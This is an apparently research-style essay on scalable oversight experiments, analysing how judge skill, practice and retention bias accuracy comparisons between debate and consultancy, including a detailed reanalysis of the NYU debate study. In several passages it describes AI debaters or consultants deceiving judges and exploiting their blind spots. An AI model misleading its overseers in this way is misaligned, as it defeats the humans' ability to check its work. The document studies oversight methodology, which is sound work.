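# Judge experience and skill in AI oversight studies: how to model and report them

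## Why the accuracy of an oversight protocol depends on who judges

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people who check their work. Researchers have proposed several protocols for it, which are sets of rules for helping a person who lacks the relevant knowledge decide which answer is right. An oversight study tests a protocol on questions whose answers the researchers already know. The person who decides is the judge, and in each session the judge considers and decides one question. The experts, who may be people or AI models, know more than the judge. The main result is usually the share of sessions in which judges picked the right answer, compared between protocols.

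In real use, nobody would have an answer key. Irving and Askell (2019) pointed out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that anyone with another source of truth could train AI on it directly. They called for experiments on questions with known answers, with people in all the roles because the AI of the time could not yet debate in ordinary language. They said a useful task must have a plausible wrong answer, experts who know more than the judge, and a judge who can check at least some facts. Many later studies met these conditions by letting the experts read a whole story or article and showing the judge only the passages the experts quoted.

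### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Irving and Askell illustrate this with a choice between a holiday in Alaska and one in Bali. The expert for Alaska objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The expert for Bali replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, so the objection fails.

Consultancy uses only one expert, who argues for an answer that is right half the time, and the judge can ask questions. A judge who hears only from the Alaska side learns about the passport but must think of the expedited service alone. A judge who believes every consultant will be right 50% of the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, and they also measured how well the judge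 did with no help.

### What goes into one accuracy figure

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported 84% accuracy for debate and 74% for consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reported 57.6% for debate, up from 41.3% before the judges read it. Both studies offered two possible answers and called the protocol debate, but their accuracies for debate differed by about 26 points.

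The two studies differed in protocol, judges, questions and experts, all of which affect accuracy, so comparing their headline figures cannot show how much of the 26-point difference is due to each. In the first study, a small group at one university judged repeatedly, answering questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The experts were people with the story in front of them, and the judges could question them and decide when to stop. In the second, people from an online recruitment site each read the finished transcript of a single debate about a little-known technology. The design ensured that about half of these judges started with a false belief about the topic. The experts were two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, with no private text.

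Studies that vary one factor at a time show that each can affect accuracy. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges were more accurate with debate than without help when the debaters had a text the judges lacked. On other kinds of question, the advantage was small or absent. Stronger debaters also raised the judges' accuracy modestly.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the most telling evidence that changing the judge can change which protocol does better. It compares debate with a protocol in which the experts work step by step towards a consensus, and it varies the judge while keeping the experts fixed. With the weakest judge, the collaborative protocol did better than debate by 6.3% on average. With stronger judges, it did worse, by 3.7% and 2.8%. These judges were AI models and the result comes from one pair of experts, so the sizes of the differences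 may not carry over to people. A study with only one kind of judge would have missed the reversal.

Judges' prior knowledge can also make a protocol look better than it is. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to an AI model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on the factual questions, participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were *less* likely to be right. This fits a simple strategy of answering when you know and deferring to the model when you don't, which does better than either alone without any skill in catching the model's errors. In Recchia and colleagues' own experiment, on specialist questions that few participants could answer, the assisted participants scored 71% and the model alone 75%. The two experiments differ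 in other ways, so this is not proof, but I would not credit the earlier gain to conversation alone.

### The argument that debate needs good judges

Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier. Strong judges can follow arguments they could never have produced, and they drop a bias once someone exposes it, so the honest debater gains from exposing it. Weak judges accept whatever confirms their existing beliefs, which rewards debaters for confirming them. Because debaters train to win, the best debater for a weak judge may be the most misleading one. If this is right, debate works for judges above some level of ability and fails below it. Irving and Askell called this threshold "only intuition" and noted that the range between clear success and clear failure might be very wide, or that the threshold might vary by question, so that even strong judges would fall below it on many questions.

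The evidence since then fits the amplifier only in part, because a judge's starting accuracy appears to be a poor guide to whether debate will help. Carro and colleagues tested some AI judges without planting any belief in them. Two of these judges fit the amplifier, as GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. But Claude Sonnet 4 started level with GPT-5.2, at 85.3%, and dropped to 79.0%, a fall just short of statistical significance. The human judges started below chance and improved.

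The pattern of a judge's mistakes may matter more than the judge's average accuracy. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris argues that debaters can exploit systematic errors by steering towards the judge's blind spots. Juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but pooling their judgments can amplify biases they share. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, still lists open problems about human judges that draw on Irving and Askell's essay.

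### Skill, experience and selection

"Good judges" can refer to the judges' skill, their experience, or how they were selected. Judge skill is how accurate a judge is compared with other judges on equally hard questions under the same protocol. Judge experience is the number of sessions a judge completed before the one being scored, counted both in total and for each protocol. Selection covers whom the researchers recruited, whom they kept, and who chose to stay.

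Suppose a judge gets 18 of her last 20 sessions right. She may have been that accurate on her first day, or she may have started at 70% and learned. She may also be the one recruit in ten who did well enough, or enjoyed the work enough, to stay. Those 20 sessions would look the same in every case, but a team that wants more judges like her would need to recruit for talent if she started out that accurate, or pay for practice if she learned.

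Irving and Askell hoped for "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur forecasters whom Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project identified by their results as unusually accurate. Those forecasters stayed accurate for years, which suggests skill, and they also improved with careful practice. Irving and Askell consider it legitimate to select judges this way, since the aim is to get the best judgments people can give, but they warn that selection can introduce its own bias.

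Studies often select judges before the first session. For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues took 106 British freelancers who had completed a miniature version of the task in a timely, committed and cooperative manner. Each then answered 48 questions over several weeks. The first wave was planned for 70 people, and 67 finished it. At least one participant handed the work to somebody else, which the rules allowed, so at least one "judge" in the data was not a single person. The researchers shuffled the questions separately for each participant, which kept hard questions from clustering at the same stage of everyone's experience. Carro and colleagues avoided differences in experience within the study by giving each person one debate, but they too selected their judges, admitting only people whose first language was English and who had a 95% approval rate on the recruitment site.

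### Log-odds, fixed effects and random effects

To separate these influences, we need a scale on which their effects can be added. Statisticians use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, or ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Percentages work poorly because a judge who is already right 95% of the time can't gain ten points.

| Chance of being right | Odds | Log-odds |
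|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 86% | about 6 to 1 | 1.82 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |

One extra unit of log-odds takes a judge from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. A simple model of an oversight study then reads:

log-odds of a right answer = baseline + protocol effect + judge deviation + question deviation

The protocol effect is a fixed effect, meaning that the model estimates a difference between named categories, such as debate and consultancy. The two deviations are random effects. The model treats each judge as a draw from a population whose deviations are usually assumed to follow a bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates the spread of that curve. It does the same for questions. A regression with both fixed and random effects is called a mixed-effects model.

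The model includes random effects because sessions are grouped by judge, and ten sessions from one judge provide less information about judges in general than one session from each of ten judges. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, includes random effects for participant and question for this reason, and *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) does the same.

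Recchia and colleagues modelled the log-odds of the probability that participants assigned to the right answer. In their second experiment, the standard deviation on this scale was 0.29 across participants and 0.85 across questions. Starting from 75%, one standard deviation either way gives a range of 69% to 80% for participants and 56% to 88% for questions. The participant figure reflects boldness as well as accuracy, but accuracy alone also varied little. Its standard deviation across participants was 4 to 6 percentage points, no more than luck could produce among equally skilled people answering 48 questions. Perhaps many participants looked equally skilled because they followed the same AI model, which was right 75% of the time.

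Such models need several sessions per judge. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, which had four questions per person, some of the fuller models failed to converge or gave degenerate fits. With one session per judge, as in the study by Carro and colleagues, researchers cannot distinguish a lasting difference in skill from a lucky guess.

### Which judges the figure is about

If three judges complete 1,000 sessions each, a study can estimate the accuracy of those three almost exactly, with the remaining uncertainty coming from the sessions and questions. A claim about a new judge is also uncertain because judges differ from one another. Another thousand sessions from the same three judges would not reduce that added uncertainty, because the study would still have sampled only three people.

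A claim about a new judge also needs a target population, which is the group of people the accuracy figure is meant to apply to. British freelancers who passed a trial task are one population, and trained full-time judges at an AI company would be another. Results from a highly selected panel are good evidence about similar panels, but they don't show how accurate people in general would be.

When log-odds are converted back to percentages, the accuracy of a typical judge differs from the average accuracy of all judges. For example, suppose a typical judge has log-odds of 1.8, or 86% accuracy, with half the judges one unit above that and half one unit below. The better half are right 94% of the time and the worse half 69%, which averages to 82%. A results section should specify which of the two it reports.

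Unequal workloads raise the same issue in plain arithmetic:

| Judge | Sessions | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| B | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| C | 10 | 6 | 60% |

Accuracy is 85% (85 of 100) when averaged over sessions, but 73% when averaged over judges. The first figure is the chance that a session picked at random from this study was judged correctly, and A judged four-fifths of those sessions. The second weights each judge equally, so it is closer to what a new judge would achieve if these three fairly represent the target population. If A had also judged most of the debates and few of the consultancies, the comparison between protocols would shift too.

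Medical statisticians know this problem from trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* distinguishes an average that weights every participant equally from one that weights every cluster equally. In an oversight study, sessions correspond to participants and judges to clusters. The two averages can differ when results depend on cluster size, and *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* reports that common mixed-effects models can then give biased estimates of both. The parallel is not exact, because a judge usually works under more than one protocol, whereas a hospital in such a trial gets one treatment. Still, adding a random effect for judges does not settle which average a study is estimating. Researchers who want the average over judges can calculate each judge's accuracy and then average those figures, although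 this makes C's ten sessions count for as much as A's eighty.

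## The New York University debate study: judge identity in a mixed-effects model

Michael and colleagues reported judge accuracy of 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy, based on 19 people who served as both judges and experts. Some worked much faster than others, some joined or left partway through, and they received feedback throughout. To check whether the result depended on who had judged what, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model with one random effect for each judge and another for each judge in each version of the task. The estimated effects show how much the judges seem to have differed. The model has no term for practice, though, and practice may have affected the results because of the order in which the team collected its data.

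### The people and the task

All 19 participants worked for New York University during data collection. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, each with at least a year of competitive debating. Six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. Most judges had practice weighing arguments before their first session.

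The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading comprehension questions about long texts. The researchers kept only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. They paired the right answer with the wrong answer that earlier readers had most often marked as the best distractor. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters, and nobody judged two questions about the same story. In 91% of debates, the judge started by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so prior knowledge can't have helped much.

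Each side opened the debate with a statement, written without seeing the other's. The judge then commented or asked questions and the debaters replied in turn, and this repeated until the judge ended the debate. Debaters had 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation from the story. A consultant's limits were twice as high, so the maximum amount of text judges received per round was the same in both protocols.

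Judges gave a probability for each answer. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. A judge who stops at once scores −0.15 with 90% on the right answer, −1 with 50%, and −3.32 with 10%. The researchers ranked everyone on a leaderboard by average score but paid them by the hour, whatever their score.

After each session, participants saw the right answer and filled in a survey about what had gone wrong or right. The group also met regularly to discuss failed sessions. Michael and colleagues wanted judges to correct their mistakes so that the debates would come as close as possible to debate between players who have settled on their best strategies. That aim is reasonable, but it means the judges' skill was probably changing while the study was measuring it.

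### Results in four settings

The study had four settings, each pairing a protocol with a type of expert. The experts were either people or GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and the judges were always people.

| Setting | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score | Sessions per judge if all 19 served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 8.1 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 5.1 |
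| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 4.6 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 4.0 |

The study had 413 sessions in total. The difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy had a p-value of 0.04, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two settings were equally accurate. The test treated every session as independent. The researchers tagged every human session that a judge got wrong, and their percentages fit 24 debates and 25 consultancies. The main comparison is therefore between 24 errors in 154 debates and 25 errors in 96 consultancies.

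Judges also scored higher in human debate under the study's scoring rule. In the other three settings, the average judge would have scored higher by stopping immediately at 50–50. Judges in human consultancy were right three times in four but scored −1.24, partly because they lost points for extra rounds and partly because they were too often confident when wrong.

Human consultancy was difficult mostly because dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 deceived judges less often. They were right in 87% of the sessions in which it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% of those in which it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could be confident once they caught the model in a clumsy lie, whereas an honest consultant could never quite remove their doubt.

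Accuracy in human debate was within 8.5 points of the researchers' estimated ceiling of 92.5%, which allows for questions whose official answer is wrong or arguable. The two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right, and the top half of the judges were each at least 90% accurate in human debate. The top half's accuracy is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because a judge whose true accuracy is 84% has an even chance of getting four out of four debates right. A ranking of judges with few sessions will therefore probably have some perfect records near the top.

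### The model, term by term

The model extends the one in the previous section by letting a judge's skill depend on the setting:

log-odds of a right answer = 1.8 + setting effect + judge deviation + judge-by-setting deviation

The intercept, 1.8, is the log-odds for a typical judge in human debate, the reference setting. It converts to a probability of 86%.

The setting effect is a fixed effect. For human consultancy it is −0.7, which leaves the typical judge with log-odds of 1.1, or a probability of 75%. The typical judge's odds fall from about 6 to 1 in debate to 3 to 1 in consultancy.

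The judge deviation is a random effect that has the same value for a given judge in all four settings. Its variance is 0.2, so its standard deviation is about 0.45 in log-odds.

A second random effect, the judge-by-setting deviation, allows for a judge who is better or worse in one setting than her general level would suggest. Its estimated variance is 0.3 for human consultancy, 0.6 for AI debate and 2.8 for AI consultancy. Human debate has no deviation term because it is the reference setting.

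A judge might be 0.4 above the typical judge overall but have a further deviation of −0.5 in human consultancy. Her log-odds would be 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2 in human debate, a probability of 90%, and 1.8 − 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.0 in human consultancy, a probability of 73%.

The standard deviation between judges within a setting is the square root of the sum of the two variances. For AI consultancy, that is √(0.2 + 2.8), or 1.73. The table converts one standard deviation above and below the typical judge into accuracy.

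| Setting | Setting effect | p-value against human debate | Standard deviation across judges | One below | Typical judge | One above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0 | – | 0.45 | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Human consultancy | −0.7 | 0.0487 | 0.71 | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| AI debate | −0.5 | 0.2646 | 0.89 | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| AI consultancy | 0.0 | 0.9435 | 1.73 | 52% | 86% | 97% |

Michael and colleagues report the effects and variances to one decimal place, so these percentages could be off by a point or two, or more where the variance is small. The conversions also treat a judge's two deviations as independent, as the paper's equation does.

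The typical judge does equally well in human debate and AI consultancy, but accuracy depends fairly little on the judge in human debate and far more in AI consultancy. In AI consultancy, a judge one standard deviation below the typical judge is barely better than chance, while one the same distance above is almost always right. Because of this wide spread, the typical judge's 86% is well above the model's implied average over all judges, which is about 78% and close to the raw 80%.

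The same estimates suggest that a judge's skill in one setting poorly predicts their skill in another. Only 0.2 of the total judge variance of 3.0 in AI consultancy is common to all the settings, so a team that picked its AI consultancy judges by their record in human debates would be choosing almost at random. The common share is larger in human consultancy, at 0.2 out of 0.5.

The judge-by-setting variance can also be read as a measure of how much judges differ in which protocol works better for them. The log-odds gap between human consultancy and human debate averages −0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.55 across judges. If the gaps are normally distributed, about one judge in ten would do better in human consultancy than in human debate. A model with only a single random effect per judge would rule this out, because it assumes the same gap for every judge.

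The estimate of 2.8 is very imprecise, and the researchers give no margin of error for it. Even if all 19 people judged AI consultancies, they averaged only four each, and a judge with four sessions can only score 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. A wide spread between judges is still plausible, because the feedback meetings produced tricks for use against GPT-4. For example, asking it to summarise the whole story could make it give away the right answer when it was supposed to be defending the wrong one. Judges who knew and used the tricks would have had a much easier task than judges who didn't. If some judges did, part of the estimated difference in skill was knowledge that a colleague could quickly pass on.

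As written, the model also could not have shown that judges varied more in human debate than in human consultancy, because it sets the variance in every other setting to the human-debate variance plus a term that can't be negative. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) provides independent support for the finding. It measured the accuracy of 21 judges directly and also found less variation in debate than in consultancy, mainly because judges differed so much when the consultant was wrong.

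### What the judge terms control for

If the strongest judges had handled most of the debates, their skill could have been mistaken for an advantage of the debate protocol. The model guards against this because the judge deviation accounts for each judge's general skill, so the setting effect depends largely on how the same judges performed in different settings.

Adjusting for judge identity changed the result very little. The raw counts, 24 errors in 154 debates and 25 in 96 consultancies, give a log-odds difference of about −0.65, close to the model's −0.7. Differences in who judged which setting therefore seem to explain almost none of the gap. This comparison doesn't show whether a couple of judges with perfect records account for much of the debate score; that requires a separate calculation.

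The model has no terms for the question, the story, the expert or the number of sessions the judge had completed.

Michael and colleagues check for question and story effects differently, by comparing the variance in correctness within each question or story with the overall variance. With right judgments counted as 1 and wrong ones as 0, 84% accuracy gives a variance of 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.13. If the question largely decided the outcome, sessions on the same question would tend to end the same way, and the variance within questions would be much smaller than 0.13. In human debate it was 0.15, both within questions and within stories. In human consultancy it was 0.21 within questions and 0.19 within stories, against 0.20 overall. The researchers conclude that they have no clear evidence that the choice of question or story strongly determines the result.

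This check was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Questions averaged 1.45 human debates and 1.57 human consultancies, so most had only one session in a setting and contributed nothing to the check. In their larger experiment, Recchia and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.85 log-odds between questions. A spread of that size here would have lowered the variance within questions from about 0.13 to about 0.12, far too small a change to see in a few dozen repeated questions. The result rules out questions that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong as the main explanation, but it is compatible with ordinary differences in difficulty, which need their own term in the model.

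The lack of a term for experts may matter more. A few unusually good liars could lower the consultancy score by themselves, because they have no opponent to correct them. The choice of expert did affect the score in this study, which fell from 80% with GPT-4 to 74% with people. The experts and judges were the same 19 people, who worked together for months. The website hid names until a session was over, but the survey asked participants whether they could guess who the others were. A judge who recognised a colleague's style might also have known how that colleague lied.

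### Consultancy came last

The team ran pilots in autumn 2022 and collected its data from February to August 2023. The study included human debate from the start, but the researchers developed the consultancy baseline only in June and added the AI debaters to their website in July. They say that data collection was "not perfectly controlled" between the settings, and attribute this to limited engineering capacity, participants' availability and their own lack of foresight.

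By June, judges who had been there since February had months of practice at human debate and none at consultancy within the main study. The judge deviation can't correct for this because it is a single number per person that doesn't change over the study. The judge-by-setting deviation may absorb some of the difference between judges who adapted to consultancy quickly and those who didn't. But any handicap that all the judges shared, such as being new to consultancy, would be part of the setting effect. The −0.7 therefore combines the effect of the protocol with the effect of anything else that differed between the settings for all judges.

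Judges' lack of practice would make consultancy look worse than it is. Judging a consultancy takes particular skills, because nobody else will point out what the consultant has left out. In the feedback meetings, participants worked out techniques such as asking for the text around a quotation, requesting evidence against the other answer, and presenting the consultant with their own version of the opposing case and watching the response. The errors fit this explanation. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The techniques were meant to draw out such evidence, so judges who had known them from the first consultancy might have made fewer of these mistakes.

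There is an equally good argument that the timing made *debate* look worse. The 154 human debates include the earliest sessions of the study, when people were new to the website, the scoring rule and judging a story they hadn't read. Every consultancy came after many of the judges had had months to practise. The regular feedback meetings began only once participants were experienced with human debate, so they couldn't help with the early debates, and most of the discussion was about consultancy and AI experts. Some of the mistakes in debates look like beginners' mistakes. In a quarter of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater.

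Which way the bias runs depends on whether practice carries over from one protocol to another. Imagine a judge who completes ten debates in spring and then five consultancies in summer:

| | Average earlier sessions of any kind | Average earlier sessions under the same protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Her ten debates | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Her five consultancies | 12 | 2 |

If practice under one protocol helps just as much under another, the judge was better prepared for her consultancies, and the study understates the advantage of debate. The study overstates that advantage if practice helps only under the same protocol, because she was then better prepared for her debates. Practice could help in both ways to some degree, and a model would need to include both counts of completed sessions to estimate the two effects separately.

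Counting only the sessions a participant judged would still miss part of their experience. Participants also argued as experts, and defending a false answer teaches someone about how others do it. The experts were improving too. In debate, practice helps both the honest and the dishonest side, but a dishonest consultant has no opponent. The experts' added experience by summer might therefore have made consultancies harder to judge, even for judges who were improving.

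Comparing the consultancies only with human debates from June onwards would remove much of the difference in general practice, although the judges would still have been newer to consultancy. Michael and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also don't report how many sessions each judge completed, except that the top two judges completed 36 human debates between them. That averages 18 each, more than double the 8.1 that an even split among 19 people would give, so the workload was clearly uneven. A distribution of sessions by judge and setting would have to come from the data that Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) deposited in the university's archive as *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*.

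### How much weight p = 0.0487 can bear

With judge identity in the model, the p-value for human debate against human consultancy rose from 0.04 to 0.0487, still just below the usual threshold of 0.05. That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.36 for the −0.7 estimate, and a 95% confidence interval from about −1.4 to just under zero. For a typical judge who scores 86% in debate, the interval corresponds to a score between 60% and almost 86% in consultancy, so the data are compatible with an advantage for debate of anywhere from about 26 percentage points to practically none.

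Small changes can push a result this close to the significance threshold across it. In the simpler test that ignores judges, one more incorrectly judged debate (25 instead of 24) would have raised the p-value from 0.04 to about 0.06.

The small number of judges is another difficulty. Software for mixed-effects models often computes p-values from a normal distribution, which suits large samples. With few judges, the *t* distribution is more cautious because its thicker tails allow for uncertainty in the estimated spread between judges. If the published p-value came from a normal distribution, recomputing it from a *t* distribution with 18 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of judges, would give about 0.06. Using 10 degrees of freedom, which might be fairer if only some of the judges served in both settings, would give about 0.08.

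The uncertainty in the −0.7 estimate also depends on the judge-by-setting variance in human consultancy, estimated at 0.3. If the true variance is 0.3 and the judges shared the work evenly, most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of sessions, and recruiting more judges for the same 250 sessions would have reduced it only a little. But 19 people with about five consultancies each provide too little data to estimate that variance precisely. If it were 1.0, which is well below the estimate for AI consultancy, the standard error would grow to about 0.40 and the p-value to about 0.08. Uneven workloads would increase both.

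The difference remains after each of these adjustments. The best estimate is still a halving of the odds, and it hardly changed when the researchers accounted for who had judged. But the study can't support much confidence in the size of the effect, and it doesn't justify treating a p-value of 0.0487 as a pass and 0.06 as a failure. The timing problem is separate, because a p-value measures only uncertainty from chance. Ten times as many sessions collected in the same order would have had the same bias.

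Evidence from outside the study supports the direction of the result more strongly than refining the p-value could. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used different judges and questions about COVID-19 claims, and found a gap of the same size, 70.1% against 60.0%. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael still presented the New York result as evidence for using debate on hard tasks once the debaters are strong enough. But he warned that it covered only one domain and that tests with AI judges on other kinds of question had been disappointing.

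## How a few practised judges can make a protocol look better

Adjusting for judge identity hardly changed the New York result. But in a study with a less even mix of judges, differences between the judges alone could produce a gap between two equally effective protocols nearly as large as the one in the New York study.

Suppose a study has 100 debates and 100 consultancies. Judges count as veterans once they have completed 20 sessions, and as novices before that. Veterans are right 90% of the time and novices 70%, under either protocol.

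| Protocol | Sessions judged by veterans | Sessions judged by novices | Right answers | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 70 | 30 | 63 + 21 = 84 | 84% |
| Consultancy | 30 | 70 | 27 + 49 = 76 | 76% |

Debate appears 8 points better, although no judge is more accurate with it. The false gap equals the difference in the veterans' share of sessions (40 percentage points) times their advantage in accuracy (20 points), or 0.4 × 20 = 8. A slightly uneven mix therefore does little harm. If veterans judged 55 of the debates and 45 of the consultancies, the false gap would be 2 points.

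Although the protocols are equally good, collecting more sessions in the same proportions makes the 8-point gap between them look more convincing. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.16 with 100 sessions per protocol and below 0.0001 with 1,000.

An uneven mix of judges can also hide a real difference between protocols. Suppose debate adds 5 points for everyone, so that veterans score 90% in debates and 85% in consultancies, and novices score 70% and 65%. If veterans judge 30 of the 100 debates and 70 of the 100 consultancies, the pooled figures are 76% for debate and 79% for consultancy, so the worse protocol looks better. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Comparing veterans with veterans and novices with novices recovers the 5 points, but researchers can do this only if they recorded how many sessions each judge had completed before each new one.

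### When practice helps more under one protocol

If practice helps judges more under one protocol than the other, the gap between the protocols depends on the mix of novices and veterans, even when both protocols have the same mix. Suppose novices score 70% under both, while veterans score 90% in debates and 75% in consultancies. The gap is then zero if all the judges are novices and 15 points if all are veterans.

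| Veterans' share of sessions | Debate | Consultancy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 70.5% | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 80% | 72.5% | 7.5 points |
| 90% | 88% | 74.5% | 13.5 points |

All three gaps are correct for the panel in question, but a reader who sees only the 7.5 would not know that debate does not help new judges.

The errors in the New York study suggest one way this could happen. In 33% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer. Practice might cure that habit, but so might a rule that Michael and colleagues suggest, which would make judges wait at least one more round in both situations. The rule would give novices part of what veterans have learned and shrink the difference between them. It would help much less when a judge can't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

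Whether practice helps more under one protocol also depends on the scale used to measure accuracy. If novices score 60% in consultancies and 85% in debates, and practice adds one unit of log-odds to both, veterans will score 80% and 94%. The gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 14 but stays the same in log-odds.

### Judges who do well may stay longer

In many studies, judges decide how many sessions to complete. If the more accurate judges complete more sessions, they count for more in the pooled accuracy, which then rises over time even if no individual judge improves.

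Suppose a study recruits 20 judges, ten of whom are right 90% of the time and ten 70%, and none of them improves. After five sessions each, two of the stronger judges and eight of the weaker ones quit, and the remaining ten judge another 20 sessions each. Expected accuracy is 80% in the first 100 sessions and 86% in the next 200. A plot of accuracy against session number would appear to show learning. If the first 100 sessions were consultancies and the next 200 were debates, debate would appear to have a 6-point advantage.

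In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) observed this kind of departure on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers checked whether descriptions of images were correct, and the researchers randomly assigned them an acceptance threshold of 96% or 70% accuracy. Of the 267 workers who could see their own rating and faced the 96% threshold, 200 stopped once they fell below it. Almost all of the 300 who could see their rating and faced the 70% threshold carried on. The threshold strongly affected who stayed but had no significant effect on how accurately people worked.

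In the same researchers' older data on about nine million annotations, the busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the work. Long-serving workers got faster, but their average accuracy ended within 1.5 points of where it began. Workers have much less to learn when checking whether a zebra has stripes than when judging a debate, so the finding about who leaves probably applies to debate judges better than the finding about practice.

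Some people leave because of bad luck. The rating in that experiment covered a worker's last 30 test items, and the 96% threshold allowed only one error. A worker who is right 95% of the time has about a 45% chance of making two or more errors in 30 items.

Weighting judges equally is not always safer than weighting sessions equally, because it can understate accuracy when judges quit after a poor start. Suppose every judge has an 80% chance of being right in each session, and anyone who gets three or fewer of the first five right quits. About 26% will leave. Those who stay will have got 89% of their first five right but will get only 80% of later sessions right, which looks like fatigue. If they each judge 20 more sessions, averaging over judges gives 75%, because the leavers' short, unlucky records count as much as the stayers' longer ones. Averaging over sessions gives the correct 80%.

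The best performers may also be the ones who leave. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, note that some tutoring software moves students on once they have mastered a skill, so the fastest learners supply the fewest attempts. An oversight team that promoted its best judges to other work would have the same problem. Lee and colleagues also refitted a well-known model of learning to 26 educational datasets, changing only which attempts they included. The estimated spread in students' starting knowledge stayed about the same, but the estimated spread in how fast they learned rose by a median of 118% under one choice and several-fold under another. When some judges supply five sessions and others fifty, estimates of how much judges differ in how fast they learn could be just as sensitive to which sessions are included.

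Researchers can check for selective retention by comparing how stayers and leavers scored at the start. *Personalized Multimodal Feedback Using Multiple External Representations* (2026) reports this comparison for two groups of physics students. In one group, 83% of the students finished, and the finishers had started 0.31 standard deviations ahead of the others. In the other group, only 34% finished, but the difference at the start was a negligible 0.03 standard deviations. The dropout rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the bias. For judges, a short test before the first session would measure starting skill better than scores from the first few sessions, since bad luck in those sessions may have made some judges quit.

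### Why many sessions from few judges give false precision

Even if the pooled figure is right on average, it can look far more certain than it is. Score each session 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and call the variance of a score V. If a judge's *m* sessions were independent, the variance of their total would be *m*V. They aren't independent, because the same person's skill affects them all. The intracluster correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between judges. It is also the correlation between two sessions by the same judge. There are *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of sessions, and each adds ICC × V to the variance of the total:

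variance of the total = *m*V + *m*(*m* − 1) × ICC × V = *m*V × [1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the number of independent sessions that would be equally informative about judges in general. Standard errors grow by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect.

In the New York model, the variance between judges in human debate is 0.2, in squared units of log-odds. Near an accuracy of *p*, one unit of log-odds changes the chance of being right by about *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.12 for the typical judge's 86%. The variance in accuracy between judges is therefore about 0.12² × 0.2, or 0.003. The total variance of a right-or-wrong score is also *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.12, and dividing the first variance by the second gives an ICC of about 0.024. Software may instead report the ICC on the log-odds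 scale, where it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 3.29) = 0.057, but that is the wrong figure to use in a design effect for percentages.

With an ICC of 0.024, the design effect is 1.2 at 10 sessions per judge and 2.2 at 50. At 50 sessions each, 500 sessions from ten judges provide about as much information as 230 sessions from 230 different people. One judge can never provide more information than about 42 independent sessions (1/ICC), however many she completes. Three judges with 1,000 sessions each would provide about as much as 120 independent sessions.

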